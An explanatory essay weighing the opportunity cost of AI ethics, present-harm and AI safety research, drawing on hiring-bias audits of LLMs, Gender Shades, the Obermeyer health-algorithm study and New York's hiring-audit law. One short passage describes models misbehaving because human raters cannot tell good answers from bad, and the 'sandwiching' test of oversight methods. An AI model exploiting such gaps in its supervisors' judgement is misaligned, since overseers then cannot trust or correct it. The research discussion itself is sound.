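# Opportunity cost in choosing between AI ethics, near-term harm and AI safety research

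## The choice between research agendas and what it costs

People who study the dangers and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) divide their work among several research agendas, and a year spent on one cannot be spent on the others. The opportunity cost of that year is the value of the best alternative given up. For example, a graduate in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, might have three years to give to research. She could audit hiring software for discrimination (near-term harm research), write about the principles of fairness such software ought to meet (AI ethics research), or study why trained models misbehave (AI safety research).

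### What each agenda does

Near-term harm research measures or reduces damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, fraud or loss of privacy. Its questions are empirical, such as which system harms which people, and by how much. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the kind of audit the graduate has in mind. For 6,007 real entry-level job postings in the United States, they invented pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, who differed only in having a distinctively Black or a distinctively White name. They told fourteen large language models (LLMs, systems that learn from text to produce text) to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each candidate. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, enough to reveal even a small gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points,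 more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment had found at large American firms. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap.

AI ethics research deals with the principles, values and social justice of AI systems, including fairness and accountability. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, the philosopher Emanuele Ratti (2025) groups this varied work by how ethics relates to the AI system. Researchers in "ethics and AI" take a norm society already holds, such as privacy, and check whether a system's outputs or purposes breach it, which they can do without examining how the system works. Those in "ethics in AI" do examine how it works, because they treat an unfair output as a design failure and look for data, metrics and training methods that would build the norm into the system. "Ethics of AI" is the study of how a system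 and the human practice around it change each other, such as how generative AI affects the intellectual skills that universities try to teach.

The graduate's fairness paper could be any of these. A likely version starts from the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called it discriminatory, and its vendor, Northpointe, disagreed. As Ratti notes, the two sides were using different measures. Northpointe relied on calibration, which means that a given risk score reflects the same chance of reoffending in every racial group. ProPublica relied on predictive equality, which means that people who do not go on to reoffend are equally likely to get a high risk score whatever their group. More data will not settle which measure a court should care about, so the project would produce an argument, perhaps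 with some mathematics.

AI safety research aims to prevent severe accidents, misuse or loss of control, chiefly from advanced AI. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, characterises it by its concern with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of comparable gravity. The day-to-day work is more modest. For example, a model may misbehave because the people who rated its answers during training could not tell good ones from bad. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe an experimental design called sandwiching that tests ways around this problem. The researcher picks a task at which the model is better than a supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries to get the model to behave well, and the expert grades the result. Researchers hope that a method that passes will still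 work once models surpass every expert and nobody can grade them, but this depends on today's models resembling later ones.

### Where the labels mislead

"Near-term" is the most misleading of the labels because it invites a contrast with "long-term". Häggström wants to drop both terms. He recalls that as late as 2021, forecasters tended to think AI that could rival humanity was decades away, but by 2024 many put it at less than ten years. Here, "near-term harm" means harm already under way, however near or distant the other dangers are. Häggström, who places his own contributions mostly on the safety side, thinks ethics and safety differ mainly in emphasis, and he attributes the hostility between them to real or perceived competition for attention and resources.

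There is hardly any boundary between AI ethics and research on near-term harm. Ratti classifies a 2019 finding by Obermeyer and colleagues as "ethics of AI," but it is also a clear measurement of present harm. They found that a widely used health-risk algorithm rated Black patients healthier than White patients who were equally sick. The algorithm used past spending on health care as a stand-in for illness, and people who cannot get care do not spend much on it.

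Ethics and safety research also overlap, mostly on value alignment, the problem of getting a system to act on human values. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared several thousand papers and found that safety researchers work on how a system can learn people's preferences, while ethics researchers ask whose preferences it should learn. But *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field.

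Harding and Kirk-Giannini would drop the division and call all work that aims to reduce harm from AI "safety". They point out that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is what was in the text it learned from. Two teams could run much the same experiment, and only the one that presented its result as a lesson about future systems would count as doing safety research in the narrow sense. They propose ranking projects by the harm each can be expected to prevent, whatever its label. They suspect that work on catastrophes would not rank above other work, but they offer no estimates.

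They acknowledge that their proposed ranking by harm prevented gives little credit to ethics research that does not aim to reduce harm. Such research can examine who can legitimately hold power through AI, or what explanation an applicant is owed after an algorithm turns her down. A funder who cares about legitimacy has to decide separately what this work is worth.

### What the graduate gives up

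Suppose, using invented numbers, that the graduate could do 10 units of good with the hiring audits, 8 with the fairness paper or 14 with the safety project. The opportunity cost of the audits is 14, the value of the best alternative, rather than 22, because she could not have done both of the other projects. If she chooses the audits, she does 10 units of good, 4 fewer than she could have done. The 14 may well be an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. For example, the safety project might have a one-in-ten chance of doing 140 units of good and otherwise do none.

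All these figures have to be counterfactual, meaning they measure the difference from what would have happened without her. If an equally keen applicant would have taken the safety post and achieved 12, she adds only 2 by taking it, leaving aside what that applicant does instead. The audits are then clearly the better choice.

A similar slip happens with whole fields. The average value of a field is the good it has done so far divided by the work that went into it. Its marginal value is what the next researcher or dollar adds, and only this bears on the graduate's decision. Here are two imaginary fields:

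| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers so far | 100 | 10 |
| Total good done | 1,000 | 50 |
| Average per paper | 10 | 5 |
| Good done by the next paper | 1 | 6 |

In Field A, the first ten papers did 600 units of good, the next forty did 350, and the last fifty did 50, or about 1 unit each. The graduate should therefore choose Field B, even though Field A has achieved twenty times as much in total. But a large funder who pays for fifty papers in Field B cannot count on getting the 6 units in the last row from each one, because the easy findings will run out there too.

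In real fields, the value of further studies does not decline this neatly. Even after Gao and colleagues had audited fourteen models, a second hiring audit was clearly worth doing. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the wording of the job posting and gave the models explicit demographic labels. Across six models whose weights anyone can download, "agentic" wording lowered the scores of female candidates, and coded exclusionary wording lowered those of non-White candidates. Someone who had read only Gao and colleagues might have concluded that newer models no longer disadvantage these groups, although the two designs differ too much for one result to overturn the other. Gao and colleagues also found that the direction of bias changed between generations of models, so each new generation partly reopens the question. Repeating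 the same test on a fifteenth model from the same generation would probably add much less.

A particular safety project may be less valuable than a particular audit, even if the typical next safety project is more valuable than the typical next audit. Judgements about whole agendas are more useful when nobody can tell good projects from bad in advance, which is common in research, or when a first job commits someone to a field for a long time.

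### Scarce resources and the people who control them

Work on one agenda has an opportunity cost for another only where both need the same scarce resource. Researchers' time is the obvious example, but not every researcher can switch easily between agendas. According to Ratti, "ethics and AI" requires real expertise in law or in moral and political philosophy and only a basic grasp of the technology, while "ethics in AI" requires people who understand the systems from within and know how companies work. A moral philosopher who stops writing about privacy could not quickly switch to studying the internals of neural networks. A machine-learning graduate could work on either, so an ethics paper may take more away from safety research when the graduate writes it than when the philosopher does.

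Grant money is easier to move, unless a donor has tied it to a purpose. The fairness paper needs hardly any computing power. The hiring audit needs some. For the racial comparison alone, Gao and colleagues put roughly 670,000 yes-or-no questions to rented models. A safety project that has to retrain large models may be impossible without enough computing power. People fight most over public and political attention, which is also the hardest resource to measure. Häggström treats it as an open empirical question whether attention to one field reduces or increases attention to the other. In any case, a single graduate uses up very little attention.

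The best alternative also depends on who is choosing. The graduate has one career, so she compares the things she could do herself. A funder can build a portfolio of projects in which the value of each depends on the others, and if it funds one more audit, it gives up the best application it could have funded instead. Governments have options besides research grants. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, so a legislature that wants more audits can make others pay for them.

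A company that closes its ethics team may spend the savings on its next product rather than on any other research, in which case safety research gains nothing. Ratti mentions the dismissal of Timnit Gebru and others from Google's Ethical AI team, and stresses that ethicists inside a firm have to persuade colleagues to accept constraints that may reduce profit.

### No effect, less effect and harm

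Critics of a research agenda tend to conflate three complaints that each need their own evidence: that the work achieves nothing, that it achieves less than something else would, and that it does harm.

Critics who call AI principles meaningless because they are too abstract to tell a developer what to do are claiming that the principles have no effect. A single useful result would refute such a claim about a whole field. Ratti also thinks the criticism misunderstands what principles are for. They are meant to be weighed, like the clauses of a constitution, and particular communities have to turn them into rules.

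Häggström quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers the replacement of humanity by more intelligent machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, which he insists "need to be confronted urgently". Hinton is ranking threats. To rank research on them, one also has to show that an extra researcher can do more about the greater threat than about the lesser one.

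In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) present as a puzzle an apparently sound argument that safety measures do harm, a conclusion they expect few to accept. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk. The chalk gets her higher, so she falls further. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail at some point, if the failure will be worse the more powerful the system is when it first fails, and if safety measures delay that failure while the power keeps growing, then safety measures make matters worse. A reader can reject the conclusion by denying that failure is certain, or by holding that some safety measures make the failure less severe, but Cappelen and colleagues consider both replies harder to defend than they look.

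An opportunity cost argument has to show only that a piece of work does less good than an alternative. Even if the graduate's hiring audits do 10 units of good, the argument succeeds if she could have done 14 elsewhere. Showing that work achieves nothing is not enough by itself, because the people doing it may have nothing better open to them. A claim of harm needs no such comparison, since harmful work should stop even if the researcher then does nothing useful. The distraction argument, which holds that attention to one class of AI risk takes attention or money from another, is a claim of harm because it concerns the work's effect on other people's resources, beyond the researcher's own lost time. Someone who argues only that the graduate could do more good elsewhere has less to prove, but must still name an alternative that she could actually take up.

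## The case that AI ethics research is futile or misdirected

The media scholar Luke Munn (2022) argues in *The uselessness of AI ethics* that ethical principles for AI do nothing to reduce its damage, that other work would do more, and that the principles are dangerous because they use up money and expertise. Other critics say that AI ethics serves the companies it criticises, that it studies the wrong problems, or that it has no bearing on existential risk. These arguments are separate, so a reply to one usually doesn't answer the others.

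### Principles that change nothing

Munn uses "ethics" to mean sets of moral principles, such as the AI codes and frameworks that governments, companies and the Vatican have published. He mentions a list of more than 80, and thinks these principles fail for three reasons.

The principles are meaningless, he says, because their key terms can mean almost anything. Under one declaration, AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, but the computing that helps people also adds to carbon emissions, which harm other creatures. A company can define "fairness" to fit a product it has already designed. He argues that the principles are also isolated, because the people who build AI learn little ethics at university and then join an industry with a record of sexism and racism. Finally, he calls them toothless because there is no penalty for breaking them. In 2019 Google announced an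 outside council to review its projects against its AI principles, but gave the council no power to stop a project.

If all this is right, developers should behave much the same with a code as without one. Munn cites interviews at five companies where everyone agreed that ethics mattered but said their own AI development took no account of it. His best evidence is an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, which tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and saw a summary of it. The rest read only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards.

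Everyone then answered 11 short dilemmas, choosing one of two actions or "unsure". In one, a developer could download data to a personal drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. Leaving out two students who had apparently not read the code did not change this result.

This is weaker evidence than Munn needs. Both groups had just read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal, and no group faced the dilemmas without either. The groups were also small. On a dilemma about collecting user data, 8 of the 29 students with the code (28%) chose the first option, against 15 of the 34 without it (44%), and the study could not show whether that gap was chance or a real effect. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge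 that a larger sample might have given a different result, and that they measured only what people said they would do. Several earlier studies in other professions found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, while others found no effect.

One side finding was more encouraging. Nineteen students recognised a dilemma based on "Dieselgate", the scandal over Volkswagen cars whose software cheated emissions tests, and none of them would have written such software. Students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to. Knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, so students who follow the news may simply be more scrupulous. But teaching notorious cases may influence students more than handing out a list of principles.

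Later research has not settled the matter. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Only two used controlled experiments. Most relied on interviews, with 27 people on average.

The interviews do suggest that companies have changed. Before 2022, practitioners had rarely heard of the free software toolkits that measure bias in a model. Since 2023, many have reported using them in their daily work. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Some companies now count good documentation towards staff performance targets.

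But more than 120 of the studies report that staff lack the necessary training, and more than 120 mention weak organisational support. Some practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to justify calling a model fair. Practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) said that, without formal oversight, each team or company decides for itself what fairness means. So there is decent evidence that ethics work has changed what some companies do, but much less evidence that fewer people are harmed as a result.

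The best reply to Munn is that his evidence concerns guidelines, which are only one product of AI ethics research. Philosophers also study questions such as whether a news feed invades its users' privacy, and their answers can be right even if engineers ignore guidelines.

Guidelines can also improve. One set expands seven broad principles into more than 70 requirements. One requirement is that developers decide how much accuracy to give up for explanation, since accuracy may matter more in a hospital and explanation more in policing. Some vagueness in the broad principles is even useful. In the COMPAS dispute, two reasonable measures of fairness conflicted, so a sensible code would make the developer choose one and publish the choice. Enforcement can come from outside the guidelines. Manufacturers certify many of their own products for the European Union's CE safety mark, but they use standards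 backed by law, and an ethical guideline can supply the content of such a standard.

This answers the charge of being "meaningless" better than the charge of being "toothless", because a requirement to audit a system binds nobody if it appears only in a guideline. But Munn also wants laws and penalties, so the disagreement is smaller than his title suggests. When asked whether it was fruitless for the ACM to want a code, in an interview that Hendrix (2022) published as *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*, Munn said no and called it "good as a starting point".

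Munn prefers two kinds of work. The first, which he calls AI justice, concerns who holds power over AI, and would have companies work with the people most harmed by their systems, such as migrants and people of colour. The second is narrower and more technical. His examples include a set of face images balanced by gender and skin type, "datasheets" that record how a dataset was collected and what it is fit for, and audits, some of which have led companies to change their products. Most people in the field would call all of this AI ethics research, so his argument supports moving effort within the field but hardly supports leaving it.

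### Work that serves the companies it criticises

Ethics washing means using ethical language or research to look responsible without changing conduct. The charge is that AI companies began to publish principles after 2016, when scandals had turned people against them, and that they did so partly to put off legislation. Steinhoff (2023), in *AI ethics as subordinated innovation network*, thinks the charge is true but too mild. His argument runs roughly as follows:

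1. A company must keep increasing its profits, or competitors will eventually destroy it.
2. Ethics sometimes conflicts with profit, and the company must then choose profit.
3. Researchers who depend on AI companies for a living must therefore either admit that their project is hopeless or settle for an ethics that profit allows.
4. Research done on those terms helps the companies adjust their products to criticism while the main business carries on.

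Steinhoff concludes that ethics researchers, including many the companies do not employ, amount to an outside research department. The term "subordinated innovation network" comes from Cecilia Rikap, who studies how large firms steer research at other organisations and keep the results. For example, up to 2019 Google had published papers with 3,397 other organisations but shared ownership of only 65 of its 25,538 patents and patent applications. Those figures cover all of Google's research, and Steinhoff has none for ethics alone.

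His company examples support the second step well. In early 2023 Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team, which worked to get ethical principles into finished products, when an executive wanted new models to reach customers "at a very high speed". OpenAI had released its GPT-2 language model in stages for fear of misuse, but after ChatGPT succeeded, OpenAI's competitors rushed out their own models, and Google did so despite complaints from employees.

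The Microsoft case fits the fourth step badly, because the company would have little reason to get rid of a team that was producing innovations it needed. Steinhoff's theory also risks fitting any outcome, since he could describe a company that adopts an ethicist's idea as appropriating her work and one that ignores it as putting profit first. He says that the paper is theoretical and would benefit from empirical research. He also grants that many people in AI ethics work outside the large companies, and that some are in conflict with them.

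The second step is the other weak point, because what is profitable depends partly on the law. If the fine for a biased model is large enough, a fair model is more profitable. Deng and colleagues found that European practitioners often traced their knowledge of responsible AI to the EU's data protection law. Privacy came first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. Research that gives a regulator a usable test for bias can therefore cost a company money, even if the company funded the research.

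Company money does not make a finding false, either. Five of the nine people who wrote the review by Deng and colleagues work at Microsoft Research, yet the review reports that nearly every study describes weak support for responsible AI compared with the push to launch products. Two of the five, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, also helped write the datasheets paper that Munn holds up as a model of useful work.

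Funding is more likely to distort researchers' choice of questions than their results. Estrada (2020), who works in the field, observes in *Ideal theory in AI ethics* that his colleagues rarely argue for prohibiting a technology outside narrow uses, and tend to criticise a particular algorithm but not the business around it. He cites a comparison with the tobacco industry, which manipulated research on smoking. Because readers can check a published error rate but not a study that nobody would fund, it makes sense to be more suspicious of a company-funded research agenda than of a single result.

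The same suspicion should apply to AI safety research, much of which happens at the companies that build the models. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, one of Steinhoff's main cases, was a precaution against misuse, which makes it closer to safety than to ethics. Someone who leaves AI ethics to escape company influence could face it again in safety research, depending on her employer.

### The wrong problems

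A different complaint is that AI ethics could do some good if ethicists worked on other problems. In *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, O'Hara (2026) sorts the field's problems into four groups and thinks ethicists should concentrate on the last.

| Group | Examples | O'Hara's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Non-problems | Superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity; AI as an accomplice of capitalism or racism | There is no evidence for the threat, and a developer can do nothing about capitalism |
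| Non-serious problems | Bias, unexplained decisions, job losses, privacy | These are practical or legal matters, or the fears are unproven |
| Non-specific problems | Carbon emissions, exploitation of gig workers, misinformation | AI is only one cause, so rules for AI cannot solve them |
| Real problems | False or offensive output that later models learn from; intellectual property, cybersecurity, defence, and a lack of diversity among developers | They call for ethical insight, and developers have some control |

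O'Hara, an emeritus fellow at the University of Southampton, blames the muddle on incentives. He says ethicists like to sit on advisory committees, and technology developers would rather discuss science fiction than do the hard work of solving real problems. He puts his hope in the character of individual developers, because he thinks people who sincerely try to avoid doing wrong usually succeed.

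His sorting is a fair guide to which problems need an ethicist, but a poor guide to where effort does the most good. He calls bias a practical problem, but problems with practical solutions are often excellent ones to work on. For example, the study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a biased health-risk algorithm was very useful. His line between specific and non-specific problems is also inconsistent, because cybersecurity is no more specific to AI than misinformation is.

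He mentions that two leading AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, put existential risk from AI at 20% or more, and he asks whether it is more serious than climate change, another pandemic or nuclear war. That is a good question, but a risk does not have to be the worst one to be worth working on. He rejects research on aligning AI with human values, yet he accepts that AI systems may act unpredictably and against human interests. He recommends better testing, which is what a lot of AI safety research consists of.

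The Hinternet's *"AI Ethics" Is a Dead End* calls one branch of AI ethics a "laundering scheme" in which a few academics approve what technology companies were going to do anyway. According to the essay, the typical question in this branch is whom a self-driving car should run over when it cannot avoid hitting someone.

Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) provide data for testing that picture in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*. They classified 526 papers from FAccT and AIES, which they describe as the field's two leading conferences. They called a paper concrete if it dealt with an existing technology or particular groups of people, and abstract if it relied on thought experiments, universal principles or mathematical definitions. They also recorded whether each paper mentioned that AI harms some people more than others.

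| | 2018 | 2021 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete papers | 41% | 59% | 52% |
| Papers silent on who is harmed | 61% | 29% | 40% |

The field was never only about runaway cars, and it had become more concrete by 2021. Birhane and colleagues are still dissatisfied, because many papers used the COMPAS data to make predictions of reoffending fairer, but few examined why the police arrest so many people in Black neighbourhoods, or whether a better algorithm would help those people at all. Estrada had similarly complained two years earlier that the field was flourishing while the industry got worse, and that his colleagues spent their time "conjuring a thousand models of fairness". He thinks this happens because people from different disciplines can easily agree that fairness is good, but find it much harder to decide what it requires in a real case.

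Abstract work can still be useful. The proof that two measures of fairness can be impossible to satisfy together is very abstract, but it shows that a court has to choose between them. Birhane and colleagues recorded what papers were about, not what they achieved, and nobody seems to have shown that concrete papers lead to more change. They recommend more work with the people whom AI harms. They mention "threats from super-intelligence" as the sort of speculation that can crowd out such work, so safety researchers cannot cite them in support of their own field.

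The critics who call AI ethics misdirected want to move it in opposite directions. O'Hara dismisses the analysis of power and oppression that Birhane and colleagues consider most promising. *The Questions Concerning the Ethics of AI* (2026), a Marxist essay in the online journal &&&, faults research on fairness, accountability and alignment for taking capitalism for granted. On this view, a fair hiring algorithm merely gives everyone an equal chance of being exploited, and the problem would vanish if workers owned the means of production. Perhaps so, but rejected applicants still need jobs in the meantime. Because the essay also criticizes alignment research, it gives our machine-learning graduate no reason to switch to safety research.

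The one figure in the essay that matters for her choice is the more than 5,000 articles on AI ethics published in a single year. Its author also reports that young philosophers consider it "smart" to write one. In a field that crowded, the next article probably adds less than the average one has. This is a better argument against writing another general paper on fairness than any argument about trolleys or capitalism, but it hardly applies to parts of the field where few people work.

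### No help against existential risk

Some people who put safety research first argue that solving today's ethical problems would do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe, which they expect to come from a failure of engineering. Engineers would have to get a system far more capable than themselves to carry out even a modest task without dangerous side effects. Neither a fairer hiring model nor complete agreement among philosophers about what fairness is would help them do that. These critics conclude that the effort should go into the engineering, because extinction would be so much worse than any of the harms ethicists work on.

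A harsher version adds that debates about ethics are easy and draw attention away from difficult technical work. The claim about distraction needs evidence of what people would otherwise have paid attention to.

The danger may not be purely technical. The rush to release chatbots after ChatGPT shows how a company might leave a known precaution unused, and people who study how to hold companies to account are working on that problem. Ethics work may also help with safety more directly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's example of hate speech and bomb-making instructions suggests that two harms with the same cause might have the same cure, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that work on fairness helps prevent existential catastrophe. Some of the companies that Deng and colleagues describe now keep databases of failures and invite users to try to make their systems misbehave, which could catch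 dangerous behaviour as well as offensive behaviour. But the overlap has limits. Balancing a set of face images, for example, probably doesn't help anyone learn how to control a superintelligent system.

Even if ethics research did nothing to reduce existential risk, it would still have value to anyone who also cares about other things. The argument can support only a comparison between ethics and safety research, and the size of the catastrophe is not enough to settle it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would destroy a million units of good. A safety project that lowers its probability by one in 10,000 is then worth 100 units, far more than the 8 that the graduate's fairness paper would achieve. If the project lowers the probability by only one in a million, it is worth 1 unit, and she should write the paper. The argument depends on an estimate of how much a typical project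 reduces the risk, which it does not include.

### An alternative without an estimate

Munn writes that in a "zero-sum world" the resources that go into principles cannot go into more effective work. He too does not estimate how large those resources are or how much good they would do elsewhere, and he does not show that the people and money could move to that work.

An estimate is especially important here because the critics' reasons for expecting little from ethics research also apply to their alternatives. If companies ignore principles because nobody penalises them for doing so, they can ignore an auditor's report for the same reason. If competition forces them to put profit first, as Steinhoff believes, they will also skip a safety technique that delays a launch.

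Suppose the fairness paper would do 40 units of good if companies acted on it, the hiring audits would do 50, and there is a one-in-five chance that companies will act on either. The expected good is then 8 units for the paper and 10 for the audits, a modest difference. A critic who applies the one-in-five chance only to the paper will compare 8 with 50 and conclude that the paper is a waste of time.

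The alternative may also depend on the work it is supposed to replace. In one of the audit methods that Munn recommends, developers check at each stage how well their system matches their organisation's principles. An organisation without principles would need to write some first. Another general list of principles, on top of the more than 80 that already exist, would probably be of little use to it.

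## The case for working on harms that AI does now

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers who study the social risks of AI and thought the letter ignored harm the industry was already doing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) quote people on this side in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. One contrasts the other side's worries with "the actual agonies of the present". Another says that elites dwell on extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first".

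Advocates of working on present harms argue that researchers have already documented them, that the people who suffer them can rarely make a company stop, and that anyone can check whether a remedy works, because the system is already in use. Some add that concern about future catastrophes distracts from present harms. Bristow and colleagues warn that the picture of two hostile camps is a caricature, and many people who work on present harms also worry about catastrophes.

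Whether this position is right depends a good deal on what work on current harms has achieved. Face analysis is a good first example because researchers later repeated their measurements.

### Face analysis

In 2017, in an audit that became known as Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The standard collections of test photographs showed mostly men and mostly people with light skin, so a product could score well on them and still fail on everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a set of photographs of members of parliament that was much better balanced by gender and skin type, and used it to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. All three products were wrong most often about women with darker skin. The researchers sent the companies their paper in December 2017 without the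 company names, and published it with the names two months later.

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini retested the same products with the same photographs and added products from two companies that the first audit had not named. For each product, the table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
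|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | No data | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | No data | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Error rates for women with darker skin fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while those for men with lighter skin, which were already low, hardly changed.

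Amazon and Kairos, which the audit did not name, had gaps in 2018 much like those the named companies had a year earlier, which suggests that the named companies improved because of the audit. The comparison is rough, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and the gains were mainly for the group that the audit had singled out. Someone else would probably have found the problem before long. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found large racial gaps in a related task. So the audit may have brought the repair forward by a year or two, which is still a good result for a study that needed only a customer's access to the products.

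Amazon's later record strengthens the case. *Saving Face* (2020) reports a test on a different set of photographs, after Amazon too had faced a public audit and updated its product. The gap in gender classification was now 0.50 points for Amazon and 0.25 for Microsoft, compared with 19.10 for Clarifai, which had not faced such an audit. Amazon's and Microsoft's products still had large gaps on other tasks. The companies seem to have fixed little beyond what auditors had tested in public.

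It is harder to say whether anybody is better off. Software that classifies faces more accurately is also more useful for surveillance. IBM tried to correct its product's weaknesses with photographs it took from Flickr without the consent of the people in them. The audit's political effect may have mattered more than its technical one. Campaigners cited the audit when they argued against police use of face recognition. In June 2020, during the protests over race and policing in the United States, IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law. The protests were probably the immediate cause of these decisions, but the audit had given the companies' critics figures to quote.

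### A health-care algorithm

American hospitals offer some patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, and use software to choose them. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had the algorithm's input data, its scores and the patients' later health for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital, information that outside auditors usually lack. At the score that automatically put a patient forward for help, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. This difference arose because the algorithm used spending as a stand-in for illness.

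The study's often-quoted estimate is that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues got a smaller gain when they trained their own algorithms, but changing a single design choice still nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, from 14.1% when the algorithm predicted cost to 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

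Optum, which made the algorithm, repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, as the researchers suggested, cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The counterfactual case for this study is stronger than the one for Gender Shades, because the bias it found could easily have lasted for years more without it. A woman can see that a camera has labelled her as a man, but a patient who never gets a call from a nurse doesn't know that a score was the reason. The usual accuracy checks did not reveal the bias because the algorithm predicted costs well. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* quotes Obermeyer as saying that "no one caught it", including the maker, the hospitals,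 the doctors and the patients.

It is less clear how much the study improved anyone's care. The 84% comes from a trial, and Obermeyer and colleagues only hoped to get the repair into a future version of the product. Optum thanked them but called their conclusion "misleading" because doctors also have a say in who gets help, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The researchers had checked this and found that doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

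New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or rebut the study, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. The actuarial firm Milliman (2020) used the study's definition of bias to test its own risk models.

Yet programmes in Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, still typically use scores that predict future cost or hospital use to choose which patients get extra help, according to *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026). In the study, which covered 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State, some clinics kept ranking patients by risk, while others began ranking them by how much the extra help was likely to reduce their emergency visits and hospital stays. The new ranking led to about 92 fewer of these visits and stays per 1,000 patient-months, with similar effects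 across racial groups.

Managers chose which clinics would switch instead of assigning them at random, and some of the researchers work for the company that provides the care, so independent researchers should repeat the test. But Sheth and colleagues measured what happened to patients, which neither of the famous audits did. Their result also casts some doubt on the earlier fix, which shared the hospitals' assumption that the sickest patients gain most from help. Some patients, such as those in a coma, are too sick to benefit from a care coordinator's call.

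### New York's hiring-audit law

Academics cannot audit every product every year, so it makes sense to require companies to arrange audits themselves. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use hiring software to hire an independent auditor each year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". For example, if 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the software.

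For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders can't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. It applies only if the software's output counts for more than any other factor or can overrule a human judgement, so two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit.

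Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. They concluded that even the published audits are poor evidence, partly because many applicants do not state their race or sex. For example, a hypothetical audit reports that 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women were selected, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is a respectable 0.84. If another 20 women applied without stating their sex and none were selected, the true rate for women is 42 in 120, and the ratio is 0.70.

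Enforcement was no better. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state comptroller, who checks how public bodies perform. The city agency in charge had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff rang the city's hotline to make some, 75% of their calls never reached the agency.

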